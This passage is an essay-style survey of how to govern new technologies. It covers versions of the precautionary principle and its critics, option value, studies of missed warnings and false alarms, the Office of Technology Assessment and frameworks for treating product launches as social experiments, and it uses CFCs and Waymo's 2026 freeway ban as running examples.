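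The weak version of the precautionary principle says that incomplete evidence isn't enough reason to do nothing, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act. In the 1970s it would have ruled out the argument that spray cans should stay on sale simply because nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. A government would still have had to decide how much evidence was enough and which measures were worth their cost.

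The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, is stronger. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Garnett and Parsons place such versions on a scale:

| | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of uncertainty | It does not justify inaction | It justifies action | The proponent must prove safety |
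| Usual response | Manage the risk; bans are very rare | Require wide safety margins; a ban is a last resort | Ban the activity until there is proof |

Under the European Commission's guidance from 2000, measures should be proportionate, reflect costs and benefits, and remain open to review. Garnett and Parsons examined 15 European laws and legal decisions and found that legislators had not followed the guidance consistently. Judges followed it more closely, because they tended to require plausible evidence of a hazard.

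### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak version but calls it a truism. He understands the strong version as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is costly. He objects that the strong version "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including regulation and doing nothing, so a rule against risky options forbids all of them.

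An official who applied the strong version of the precautionary principle to refrigerators in 1930 would have had to refuse Freon, since nobody could prove that it would never hurt anyone. The official would also have had to ban the ammonia and sulphur dioxide machines, which were already killing people. Banning all refrigerators would have broken the rule too, because spoiled food makes people ill.

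Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and miss others. They mind losing something more than missing out on an equal gain, and they tend to trust nature more than machines. They also notice dangers that come easily to mind, pay too little attention to how likely those dangers are, and overlook the side effects of regulation. Someone who thinks only about Freon's unknown dangers will find the strong version of the principle clear, but only because they have overlooked the dangers of ammonia.

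### Steel's reply

Critics such as Sunstein argue that the precautionary principle is either trivial or incoherent. The philosopher Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls this the "dilemma objection" and rejects several earlier answers to it. Some defenders apply the principle only when the evidence of harm passes a minimum threshold. But the evidence that a precaution has harmful side effects can pass the same threshold, and the principle then supports both taking the precaution and not taking it. Other defenders consider only the danger that prompted the precaution. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection would then ignore the risk of resistant bacteria, and Steel sees no justification for leaving out a plausible and serious harm.

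His own answer is to build each version of the principle from three parts: a kind of harm, a standard of evidence for that harm, and a precaution to take if the evidence meets the standard. The version must also be consistent, meaning that it must not rule out the precaution when officials apply it to the precaution itself. Among the precautions that pass this test, officials should prefer the cheaper ones.

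Steel's main example is climate change. He argues that warming could be catastrophic for many millions of people, while an effective carbon tax would reduce world output in 2050 by an estimated 1% to 3.5%, which is costly but not catastrophic. A version of the precautionary principle that applies only to catastrophes would therefore recommend the tax and give no reason to avoid it.

The method also works well for CFCs. Suppose the harm is serious illness or death, and the standard of evidence is a detailed mechanism with some supporting data. This version would have supported replacing ammonia with Freon in 1930 and banning CFC spray cans in 1976. The spray can ban would have passed the consistency test because pump sprays didn't poison people. An immediate ban on CFCs in refrigerators would have failed the test because it would have brought back the poisonous fluids, but officials could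 have required manufacturers to reduce leaks. American regulators made much the same distinction in 1978.

Steel's reply answers the charge of paralysis, but the verdict now depends on which harm and which standard of evidence officials choose. Officials who demanded measured damage would not have restricted spray cans in 1976, and officials who accepted a bare possibility of harm would have rejected Freon in 1930. Reviewing Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Neil Manson complains that Steel never explains what makes something a catastrophe, or how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. Manson also suspects that the same possible harm counts at least twice if scientists lean towards caution when they assess the evidence and regulators then apply a cautious rule to the scientists' findings.

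Steel notes that writers have based precaution on decision rules that contradict each other. Suppose a technology will bring either a gain of 150 or a loss of 120, rejecting it will bring 0, and nobody knows the probabilities. The *maximin* rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case, which means rejecting the technology. The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best available result. Rejecting the technology could fall short by 150 and introducing it by only 120, so following this rule means introducing it.

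### Rules that favour permission

The philosopher Max More, in *The Proactionary Principle* (2004), puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. He starts from the claim that the freedom to innovate is valuable, even critical, to humanity. In his view, anyone who proposes a restriction should count the opportunities it would destroy, judge natural and technological risks by the same standard, put known threats before hypothetical ones, and keep the restriction in proportion to the probable harm. More believes that wide use of the precautionary principle in the past would have deprived people of chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. In a 2005 revision under the same title, he says people should count lost opportunities "as fully as direct effects".

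Leaded petrol is a bad case for putting the burden of proof on a technology's critics. After Alice Hamilton and others warned against it in 1925, an official American committee did a short study and found no good grounds for a ban. Industry-funded scientists then did most of the research for about forty years, and the United States did not completely ban leaded petrol for cars until 1996. Max More could reply that lead was a known poison and that his principle gives known threats priority. But the critics had to show that the small amounts in exhaust fumes were harmful, and the companies best able to investigate had the least reason to do so. Requiring manufacturers to prove safety would at least give them a motive to run the tests.

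The American policy analyst Adam Thierer defends a similar rule in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they arise. This suits much of the internet, where a company can quickly correct a faulty service, but it suits thalidomide much less well. When Frances Kelsey held up the drug's approval in 1960, she had found gaps in the manufacturer's evidence but had no compelling case that the drug was dangerous. Under Thierer's rule, it would have gone on sale while she looked for proof. He allows for precaution where grave and irreversible harm is likely, but nobody knew at the time that thalidomide was likely to cause such harm.

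Harsimony (2026), in *Prioritize real benefits over speculative harms*, suggests as a rule of thumb that if something has clear benefits now and only speculative harms later, people should keep it until the harms appear. One of his examples is self-driving cars, which passengers like and which are safer than human drivers, but which might make congestion worse. He points out that the reverse rule, which puts concrete harms ahead of speculative benefits, would have banned the Wright brothers' test flights. People could use the reverse rule against nearly any invention, since nearly all of them do some harm during development.

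Harsimony accepts that his heuristic will sometimes fail. He also says that when benefits and harms are both concrete or both speculative, people must weigh them in the ordinary way. The heuristic is therefore little help before a launch, when the benefits, like the harms, are usually speculative.

The heuristic does badly on CFCs, which were in use and had obvious benefits. In 1974 the damage to the ozone layer was only a prediction, so under the heuristic every spray can would have stayed on sale until the ozone hole was discovered in 1985. At the 1974 rate of production, those eleven years would have added about nine million tonnes of these long-lived gases. The heuristic treats a detailed prediction from known chemistry as just as "speculative" as an idle guess, and it does not account for how large a harm might be. Harsimony would let AI development continue until concrete harms appear,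 but he concedes that people who think its risks are too great for any rule of thumb may be right.

### How much doubt justifies a restriction

A burden of proof works like a threshold. Suppose a technology is worth 100 if it proves harmless and −120 if it proves harmful, and that officials have to decide once and for all. If h is the probability that it is harmful, they should permit it when

100(1 − h) > 120h

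which means when h is below about 45%. If the possible loss were 1,000, the threshold would fall to about 9%, and if the loss were only 10, it would rise to about 91%.

Strong precaution is therefore reasonable where the possible loss is much greater than the possible gain, and More's rule is reasonable where the possible loss is much smaller. Neither is a sensible default for every technology. The calculation also assumes that officials cannot learn more or change their minds, but they often can.

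### What it is worth to wait

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined this problem in 1974, using the example of building on wild land that nobody could later restore. They showed that when more information is on its way, an irreversible project needs more than a positive expected value to be worth starting now, even for someone who does not mind risk. People who build at once give up the chance to act on what they are about to learn, and the value of keeping that chance is called *option value*.

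Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of yielding +100 and a 40% chance of yielding −120. Officials can introduce it now or wait for research that will show which outcome will occur. Waiting reduces the benefit by a tenth.

| Choice | If it is good (60%) | If it is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce it now, irreversibly | +100 | −120 | 12 |
| Wait, then introduce it only if it is good | +90 | 0 | 54 |
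| Introduce it now and undo a failure at a total cost of 15 | +100 | −15 | 54 |

Introducing the technology irreversibly is worth 12, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting is worth 54. Delaying a good technology loses 6 on average, but waiting also avoids an average loss of 48. The difference of 42 is the value of keeping the choice open. In this example, waiting is better unless the delay reduces a good technology's benefit by more than 80%.

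Waiting for the research and acting on its result is better than introducing the technology now if the research is right more than about 59% of the time, whichever kind of technology this is. If it is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth about 34.

The last row of the table shows that people should introduce the technology at once if they can undo a failure for a total of less than 15, including the damage it does before they stop it. They will learn from experience and lose less than by waiting.

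Option value is a reason to prefer the choice that is easier to reverse, which is not always the status quo. In 1976, the American government could have lifted a ban on CFC spray cans within months if the warning about the ozone layer had proved false, but nobody could have taken the gas back out of the air, so a ban kept more choices open than permission did. Sometimes the effects of a restriction are the ones that cannot be reversed. The economist Robert Pindyck has pointed out that firms may have to spend heavily on equipment to comply with an environmental rule and cannot recover the money if the danger turns out to be imaginary, which is a reason to wait before regulating.

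### If only use reveals the truth

The example assumes that officials can learn from research what the technology will do before anyone uses it. Under the Collingridge dilemma they often can't, because the harm becomes visible only after the technology has spread. If the effects can be learned only through use, officials learn nothing by waiting. They could introduce the technology after a delay, which is worth 6, or never introduce it, which is worth 0. Introducing it now is worth 12, so waiting no longer has an advantage.

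In *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, published on The Technium, the American writer Kevin Kelly argues that incomplete evidence is normal for a new technology. Tests on a few early cars could show whether the engine would explode or the brakes fail, but accumulated fumes, long commutes and traffic jams appeared only once there were millions of cars. Kelly concludes that people should try a new technology immediately, keep testing it for as long as they use it, and compensate victims quickly. If one use does more harm than good, they should look for a better use instead of banning the technology. For example, he suggests moving the insecticide DDT from crop-spraying to protecting homes against malaria.

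This is good advice if mistakes are easy to correct. Collingridge also argued that they become harder to correct as a technology spreads. Suppose that in the example a failure would cause a total loss of 30 if people discovered it after two years and 110 if they discovered it after ten. Introducing the technology now would be worth 48 in the first case and 16 in the second. When people can learn about a technology only by using it, most of the remaining gain comes from finding faults early and keeping them easy to undo, for instance by introducing the technology in stages.

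Kelly also exaggerates how much people can learn only from use. Molina and Rowland predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer before anyone had measured the damage, although they relied on Lovelock's measurements of CFCs already in the air. Waiting has value only if somebody uses the time to investigate the right question. Delaying CFCs by five years in 1930 would probably have taught nobody anything, but five years of research in the 1960s might have revealed the problem.

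### Missed warnings

How cautious officials should be also depends on which mistakes they tend to make. The 14 case studies in the European Environment Agency's first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* all describe missed warnings, including those about asbestos and radiation. Injuries from radiation were reported as early as 1896. The agency suggests in its introduction that warnings are missed because the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, and it is clear who will pay them, while the costs of inaction tend to come later and fall on people nobody can yet identify.

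The case studies are good evidence that authorities have ignored credible warnings, with terrible consequences. But the editors chose hazards they already knew were real, so the collection cannot show how often such warnings turn out to be right. The agency asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none it considered suitable.

### Alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner looked for false alarms for the second volume, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They searched publications and websites for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of works by writers who thought society overreacts to risk. They counted a case as genuine only if regulators had acted against a suspected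 risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist.

| Their verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
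| The precaution would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| It was a false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were food irradiation, a mass vaccination against swine flu, and extra planting of maize against a crop disease that did much less damage than expected.

The nitrite case shows that regulators can avoid Sunstein's paralysis. Nitrites in cured meat can form carcinogens in the body, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978, American regulators required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Residual nitrite eventually fell by about 80%, with no loss of protection against botulism. This measure passed Steel's consistency test, which a ban would have failed.

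Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that the fear of them is misplaced, but their method does not support so strong a claim. They count a case as a false alarm only if there is good evidence of safety, which excludes the 32 unsettled cases. If all 32 turned out to be harmless things that regulators had restricted, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the 88 cases on their list. The list is a collection of complaints, not a random sample of regulations, so it cannot show how often precaution is mistaken or whether false alarms are rarer than missed warnings.

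The count first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the study classified risks as real on weak grounds. According to Cox, it sometimes treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, or an association in health statistics as a proven cause. Cox argued that under such criteria even a nonexistent risk can count as real. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false alarms are few.

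The definition of a false alarm also leaves out two kinds of mistake. It doesn't cover a rule against a real but tiny risk, even if the rule costs far more than it saves. It also doesn't cover the MMR scare, because no government restricted the vaccine. Many British parents still refused it, and a measles outbreak in and around Swansea in 2012 and 2013 had more than a thousand reported cases.

### A precaution that did harm

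In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with swine flu, and one died. The virus resembled the 1918 strain, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, saying, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution." About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six deaths. Roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people had developed the disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

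One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. This would have kept the choice open, because production took months and had to start early, but the injections, which did the harm, could have waited. The head of the government's disease control centre and a few colleagues seem to have discussed the idea only during a break. They rejected it because they thought distributing the vaccine would take too long. They had some reason to think so, since a flu epidemic in 1957 had arrived when only about a quarter of the doses had been used. Hansen and Tickner think that, given what scientists knew in 1976, the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong.

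### A costly delay

Hansen and Tickner suggest that over-regulation may do less lasting damage because people can quickly notice it. Two of their four cases are evidence against this. Saccharin carried a cancer warning in the United States from 1977 until 2000, and food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects in food, waited many years for approval.

American regulators allowed irradiated bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968 after animals fed on irradiated food had fewer surviving young, which was a reasonable response to the evidence. In 1981 the World Health Organization reviewed the research and concluded that food irradiated at moderate doses was safe. American regulators permitted irradiated spices in 1983 but did not permit irradiated poultry until 1990. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the benefits of irradiation would be 2.2 to 2.8 times its costs, and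 that treating 10% of poultry would save up to $50 million a year. By that estimate, waiting nine years after the review to approve irradiated poultry cost up to $450 million.

The true figure may be much lower. Many shoppers did not want irradiated food even when it was legal, and better hygiene in farms and factories could have prevented some of the same illnesses. A similar dispute surrounds Golden Rice, a genetically modified rice that supplies vitamin A. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that a decade's delay in introducing it had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India alone. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover replied that the rice had not been ready for farmers to grow, so earlier approval would have saved far fewer people.

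## Assessing a technology before launch and during use

*Technology assessment* is the organised study of a technology's likely effects to help people decide what to do about it. Most of it happens before launch, so assessors have to rely on forecasts. Because forecasts of social effects are so unreliable, some philosophers favour introducing a technology cautiously and learning from what happens.

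### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, members of the US Congress complained that they had to judge new technologies mostly on the word of the agencies that wanted to build them. Senator Edward Bartlett said in 1963 that committees too often took advice from the scientists who would spend the money. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology.

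OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. It could begin a study only at the request of a committee chair, its governing board, or its director after consulting the board. The board's voting members were six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the two parties. OTA's reports informed debates in Congress without recommending a particular policy.

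Waiting for committees to ask was a poor way to get early warnings, because committees rarely ask about dangers nobody suspects. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* reports that some critics were disappointed with OTA's early years, when it mainly assisted committees. OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, wanted more independence and had the staff draw up their own list of priorities, from uses of technology in space to its effects on inflation and employment.

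Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, after Republicans won control of both houses and promised to shrink the government. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes Republican senators who argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties. Other critics said OTA's reports came too late to help legislators or that some were biased, though many readers found the reports balanced and authoritative. The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive it by funding it again. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, has taken over part of the work, but it produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

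Nobody seems to have checked systematically how many of the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA's) forecasts came true. Five staff members reviewed 18 OTA reports after the director authorised the exercise in 1992, but they were judging the quality of the policy analysis. The forecasts would be hard to score anyway, because Congress might have prevented a predicted harm by acting on the warning. OTA's good reputation therefore shows that many people trusted its reports, but not that its forecasts were accurate.

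### Three levels of analysis

*Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (Brey, 2012) proposes looking ahead more systematically by examining a technology at three levels. Nuclear technology illustrates these levels well.

The *technology* level covers a family of techniques, in this case those for splitting and fusing atomic nuclei. Assessors look for problems that almost any use of these techniques will bring, and for the risk that they will lead to something terrible. Before anyone had built a nuclear power station, it was clear that every reactor would produce radioactive waste and that the same physics could produce a bomb.

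At the *artefact* level, assessors examine what engineers make with the techniques. Nuclear technology has led to reactors, bombs, smoke detectors and food irradiation, which raise different problems. For example, a reactor accident can contaminate land for miles around, while a smoke detector contains too little radioactive material to do this.

The *application* level concerns a particular use in a particular setting. One reactor may supply electricity from a site that its neighbours have accepted. The builders of another reactor with the same design may have ignored nearby townspeople's worries about pollution, or its owner may be a government that wants plutonium for weapons. Brey thinks that for nuclear technology, specific issues about weapons and energy probably matter more than the general ones.

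Assessors need more forecasts at the artefact and application levels than at the technology level. Brey would ask engineers about the techniques. For artefacts and applications, he would use published forecasts and consult a wider group, including historians, sociologists and marketing experts. Ideas can even come from science fiction, if experts check that they are plausible. Assessors could avoid most of the uncertainty by staying at the technology level, but they would miss any problem that depends on how people use a particular device. Brey therefore prefers to forecast, as far as forecasts can be reliable.

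The assessors then compare the forecasts with a checklist of harms, rights, justice and well-being. They have to turn each value into something they can test. To test for privacy, for example, they ask whether the technology is likely to let people control who sees information about them. Finally, they judge how serious and likely each problem is, and identify where values conflict.

Brey admits that such forecasts will always miss some uses and include others that never happen. He gives no rule for combining many uncertain judgements into a verdict. The method also relies heavily on expert opinion, which had the lowest success rate in Mullins's comparison of forecasting methods, though nearly all of those forecasts came from one document. The method is more useful for raising questions than for answering them. For example, Brey's checklist includes environmental harm, so assessors using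 it in 1930 would have had to ask whether CFCs could cause any, and chemists would probably have said no.

### Introduction as a social experiment

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) argues that better forecasts will not remove all surprises, and that forecasters can draw attention to the wrong dangers. Its example is the fear that tiny self-copying robots would consume all the matter on the planet, which distracted people from more likely problems with nanotechnology.

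Van de Poel calls a technology *experimental* if people haven't used it enough to judge its risks and benefits from experience. Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, was experimental, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can be experimental in only some respects. People have run nuclear reactors for decades but have hardly any experience storing waste that must stay isolated for up to 10,000 years.

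Introducing an experimental technology is an experiment on society, whether or not anyone calls it one. Van de Poel therefore does not ask whether the technology is good. He asks whether it is acceptable to try it under the conditions that somebody proposes. He derives 16 conditions from the ethics of medical experiments, including the Nuremberg Code, which followed the Nazis' experiments on prisoners. The table applies some of them to Freon:

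| Condition | Freon from 1930 |
|---|---|
| Use other reasonable ways to learn about the risks first | Animal tests showed that it was not poisonous, but nobody tested its effect on the atmosphere |
| Contain the risks | It was sealed inside refrigerators, but these leaked, and spray cans released it on purpose |
| Monitor the effects | No instrument could detect it at the levels present in the air |
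| Increase the scale gradually | Sales passed a million pounds in the first full year |
| Be able and willing to stop | Spray can makers could switch quickly, but refrigerator makers had no safe substitute |
| Get approval from a democratic body | The manufacturers decided for themselves |

The remaining conditions include avoiding lock-in and making clear who is responsible for what.

Medical researchers normally need the informed consent of each participant, and Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed the same principle for technology in a 1983 engineering textbook. Van de Poel thinks this is usually impossible. Nobody can identify everyone a chemical plant might harm, and even if they could, one person's refusal would block the plant, however much good it would do. People would also need information about the risks, which nobody has yet. He would instead inform the people affected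 and ask a democratic body for approval. He adds conditions to stop a majority from sacrificing a minority. People should be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, its risks and benefits should be shared fairly, and vulnerable people should be left out, get extra protection or receive particular benefits.

Medical codes also require the benefits to justify the risks. Van de Poel drops this condition because people don't know enough about an experimental technology to apply it. He requires only that they can reasonably expect some social benefit. Almost any product could pass that test, so the other conditions have to provide most of the protection.

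Stronger moral reasons can override his conditions, and people should revise them with experience, so he does not offer them as a checklist. A technology could meet all of them and still do more harm than good, but this would not prove that it was wrong to try it.

It is less clear that anyone runs such an experiment. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* points out that if introducing a technology is a real experiment, stopping it should be possible in principle. According to *Editors' Overview*, which introduces a collection of papers on the subject, Kroes argues that "control" loses its usual meaning in experiments on systems of people and machines. Unlike a chemist, who is outside the experiment, the officials and voters who would have to stop a technology may have come to depend on it themselves.

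### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge was also more interested in correcting mistakes than in predicting them. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often reduce his advice to watching for errors and choosing technologies that are easy to correct. Collingridge also wanted people to keep several technical options available, to rely less on a few experts, and to choose options with low fixed costs when they do not know how much correcting a mistake would cost. He thought many small units were often better than a few large ones, even though large units can be cheaper to run.

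A simple example shows what this flexibility is worth. Suppose a town can buy one large power plant for 80 or ten small ones for 10 each. If the design works, the small plants cost 20 more in total. If it has a fault that appears once the town has built two small plants, the town has wasted 20 instead of 80. Let p be the probability of such a fault. The expected spending on the design is 80 for the large plant, and for the small ones it is

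100(1 − p) + 20p = 100 − 80p

The small plants are therefore the better choice if p is above 25%. But if the fault appears only after the town has built all ten, the small plants cost 100 whether or not the design works, and the large plant is always cheaper. Building in small steps helps only if people can learn from one step before taking the next.

Collingridge owed much of this to the American political scientist Charles Lindblom, who favoured small changes that the affected groups adjust to and bargain over. In 1992 Collingridge wrote that such groups should share power, "each having a veto". Van de Poel's objection to individual consent applies here too, since a group's veto can also block a beneficial technology. A veto can also protect a harmful technology. If CFC manufacturers had held one in the 1970s, they could have used it to keep CFCs in spray cans.

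Genus and Stirling's main criticism is that Collingridge did not say how to decide in advance who will be affected, or how those people could influence a decision against powerful opponents. Collingridge did see how much damage a dominant expert can do, and he wanted experts to disagree in public. Robert Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on lead in the 1930s, worked for the makers of the lead additive in petrol, and his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

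Genus and Stirling develop Collingridge's approach by considering the qualities of a technology and of the process behind it, as well as its predicted consequences. They want innovation to be open, include the people affected, proceed in small steps, and remain diverse, flexible and reversible. People can check much of this before launch. But they can still approve something harmful through an open and inclusive process, and the qualities can conflict. For example, including more people can make a decision slower to reverse. Genus and Stirling also admit that small steps seem poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which require large and urgent changes.

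### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are well suited to learning during use because a crash is immediate and easy to notice. The American company Waymo gives more than half a million driverless rides a week on city streets. It tested its cars on freeways for years before offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. A year later, it offered freeway trips in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

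*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Compared with similar human drivers, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, studied about 50 million miles and found a smaller but still large difference. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos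 Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers, but both this analysis and the earlier one found that Waymo crashed less often.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused driverless freeway rides in the other states.

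The ban does not contradict the injury figures. An incident that injures nobody adds nothing to a count of injury crashes, however dangerous it was. An average can also hide a problem on one kind of road. Suppose 95% of the miles are on city streets, where the cars crash 90% less often than people do, and 5% are on freeways, where they crash twice as often. If human drivers crash equally often per mile on both, the cars' overall crash rate is

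0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.195

of the human rate, a reduction of about 80%. Nothing suggests that Waymo's freeway record is this bad, but an overall figure of 82% could not rule it out.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the 270 million miles were driven by versions no longer in use. The distance is also too short to compare death rates reliably. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three. The baseline is a human driver covering the same miles, but some passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home.

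The case is fairly encouraging evidence that people can stop a trial. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California acted six days after the cars entered the closure and changed Waymo's permit only for freeways, so cars on city streets kept running. Correcting the fault proved harder. After similar incidents in May led to a restriction, Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars then entered construction zones again.

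It is unclear whether the ban made people safer. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, passengers who switch to ordinary taxis face more danger than before. The totals Sataua quotes do not separate freeways from streets, so they cannot be used to check this. The best argument for the ban is option value, applied here to one part of a service. California can lift the ban once Waymo shows the fault is gone, but nobody can undo the death of a road worker.

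### Slow and irreversible effects

Driverless cars can also have effects that crash monitoring would miss. Cheap rides could lead people to move further from work, or cities to cut bus services, and these changes may take decades. Slow effects are the hardest to deal with in a social experiment. CFCs, for example, were on sale for more than forty years before anyone warned that they could damage the ozone layer.

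Gradual introduction gives little protection against harm that takes many years to appear. If use of a product doubles every two years and its harm appears after 20 years, people will by then be using about a thousand times as much of it as at launch (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Officials could hold use at its original level for those 20 years, but this would amount to a 20-year ban for nearly everyone.

Stopping a technology also does little about harm that continues by itself. CFCs already in the air stayed there after governments banned them, and a reactor's waste remains dangerous after the reactor closes. Van de Poel's last condition is that harm should be reversible or, if it can't be, that victims should receive compensation. But nobody can compensate the dead, and a fund for victims of a waste leak in 5,000 years would have to outlast every institution that exists today.

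Van de Poel's conditions require much less forecasting than a full cost-benefit analysis, but officials still need some forecasts to tell whether a proposal meets them, even the one on containment. For example, a few pounds of gas sealed in a steel pipe would have looked like a well-contained experiment in 1930. To see that it was not, an official would have had to know that leaked gas could reach the stratosphere and do damage there.

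### People who never agreed

Waymo's passengers choose to get into the car, but a worker repairing the freeway can withdraw from the experiment only by finding another job. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work, where many employees would be in the same position as that worker. Users may also have little choice, as with the students who stayed on TikTok partly because their friends did.

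Approval by a democratic body is meant to make up for this, but the body has to represent the people at risk. California's regulators could act for road workers in California, but in Arizona, Florida and Texas, Waymo itself decided on the November pause. Damage to the ozone layer affected everyone on Earth, including people not yet born, and no democratic body represents them all.

The objection that people did not consent to a risk also applies to refusing a technology. People injured by human drivers never agreed to that risk either, and if driverless cars are as safe as the figures suggest, delaying them exposes more people to it. Lack of consent is therefore not enough reason to stop a trial, but it gives officials a reason to pay particular attention to people who bear the risk and get little in return.

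### Monitors who choose their own measure

The company that runs a service usually has the most data about it and decides what to publish. Waymo reports injury crashes, which are a reasonable measure of safety, and it may not have chosen them to mislead anyone. But California's regulators restricted its cars for entering closed construction zones on freeways. If the regulators had looked only at the company's injury figures, they might not have noticed this problem until somebody was hurt.

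Regulators could reduce this problem by deciding before launch what to measure and what result would stop the trial. For example, they could require a company to suspend freeway rides if its cars enter more than two closed construction zones per million freeway miles. The company could not argue afterwards that such incidents do not matter. It would also have to give outsiders the underlying data, including records of incidents in which nobody was hurt.

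However, a fixed measure can become a target. A company could meet this one by sending its cars around every road with planned construction, and the cars would still be unable to handle an unexpected closure. Measures chosen in advance also cover only dangers somebody has already thought of, so it helps if some researchers are free to look elsewhere. Lovelock measured CFCs in the air to trace how air moves, not to check whether they were safe.
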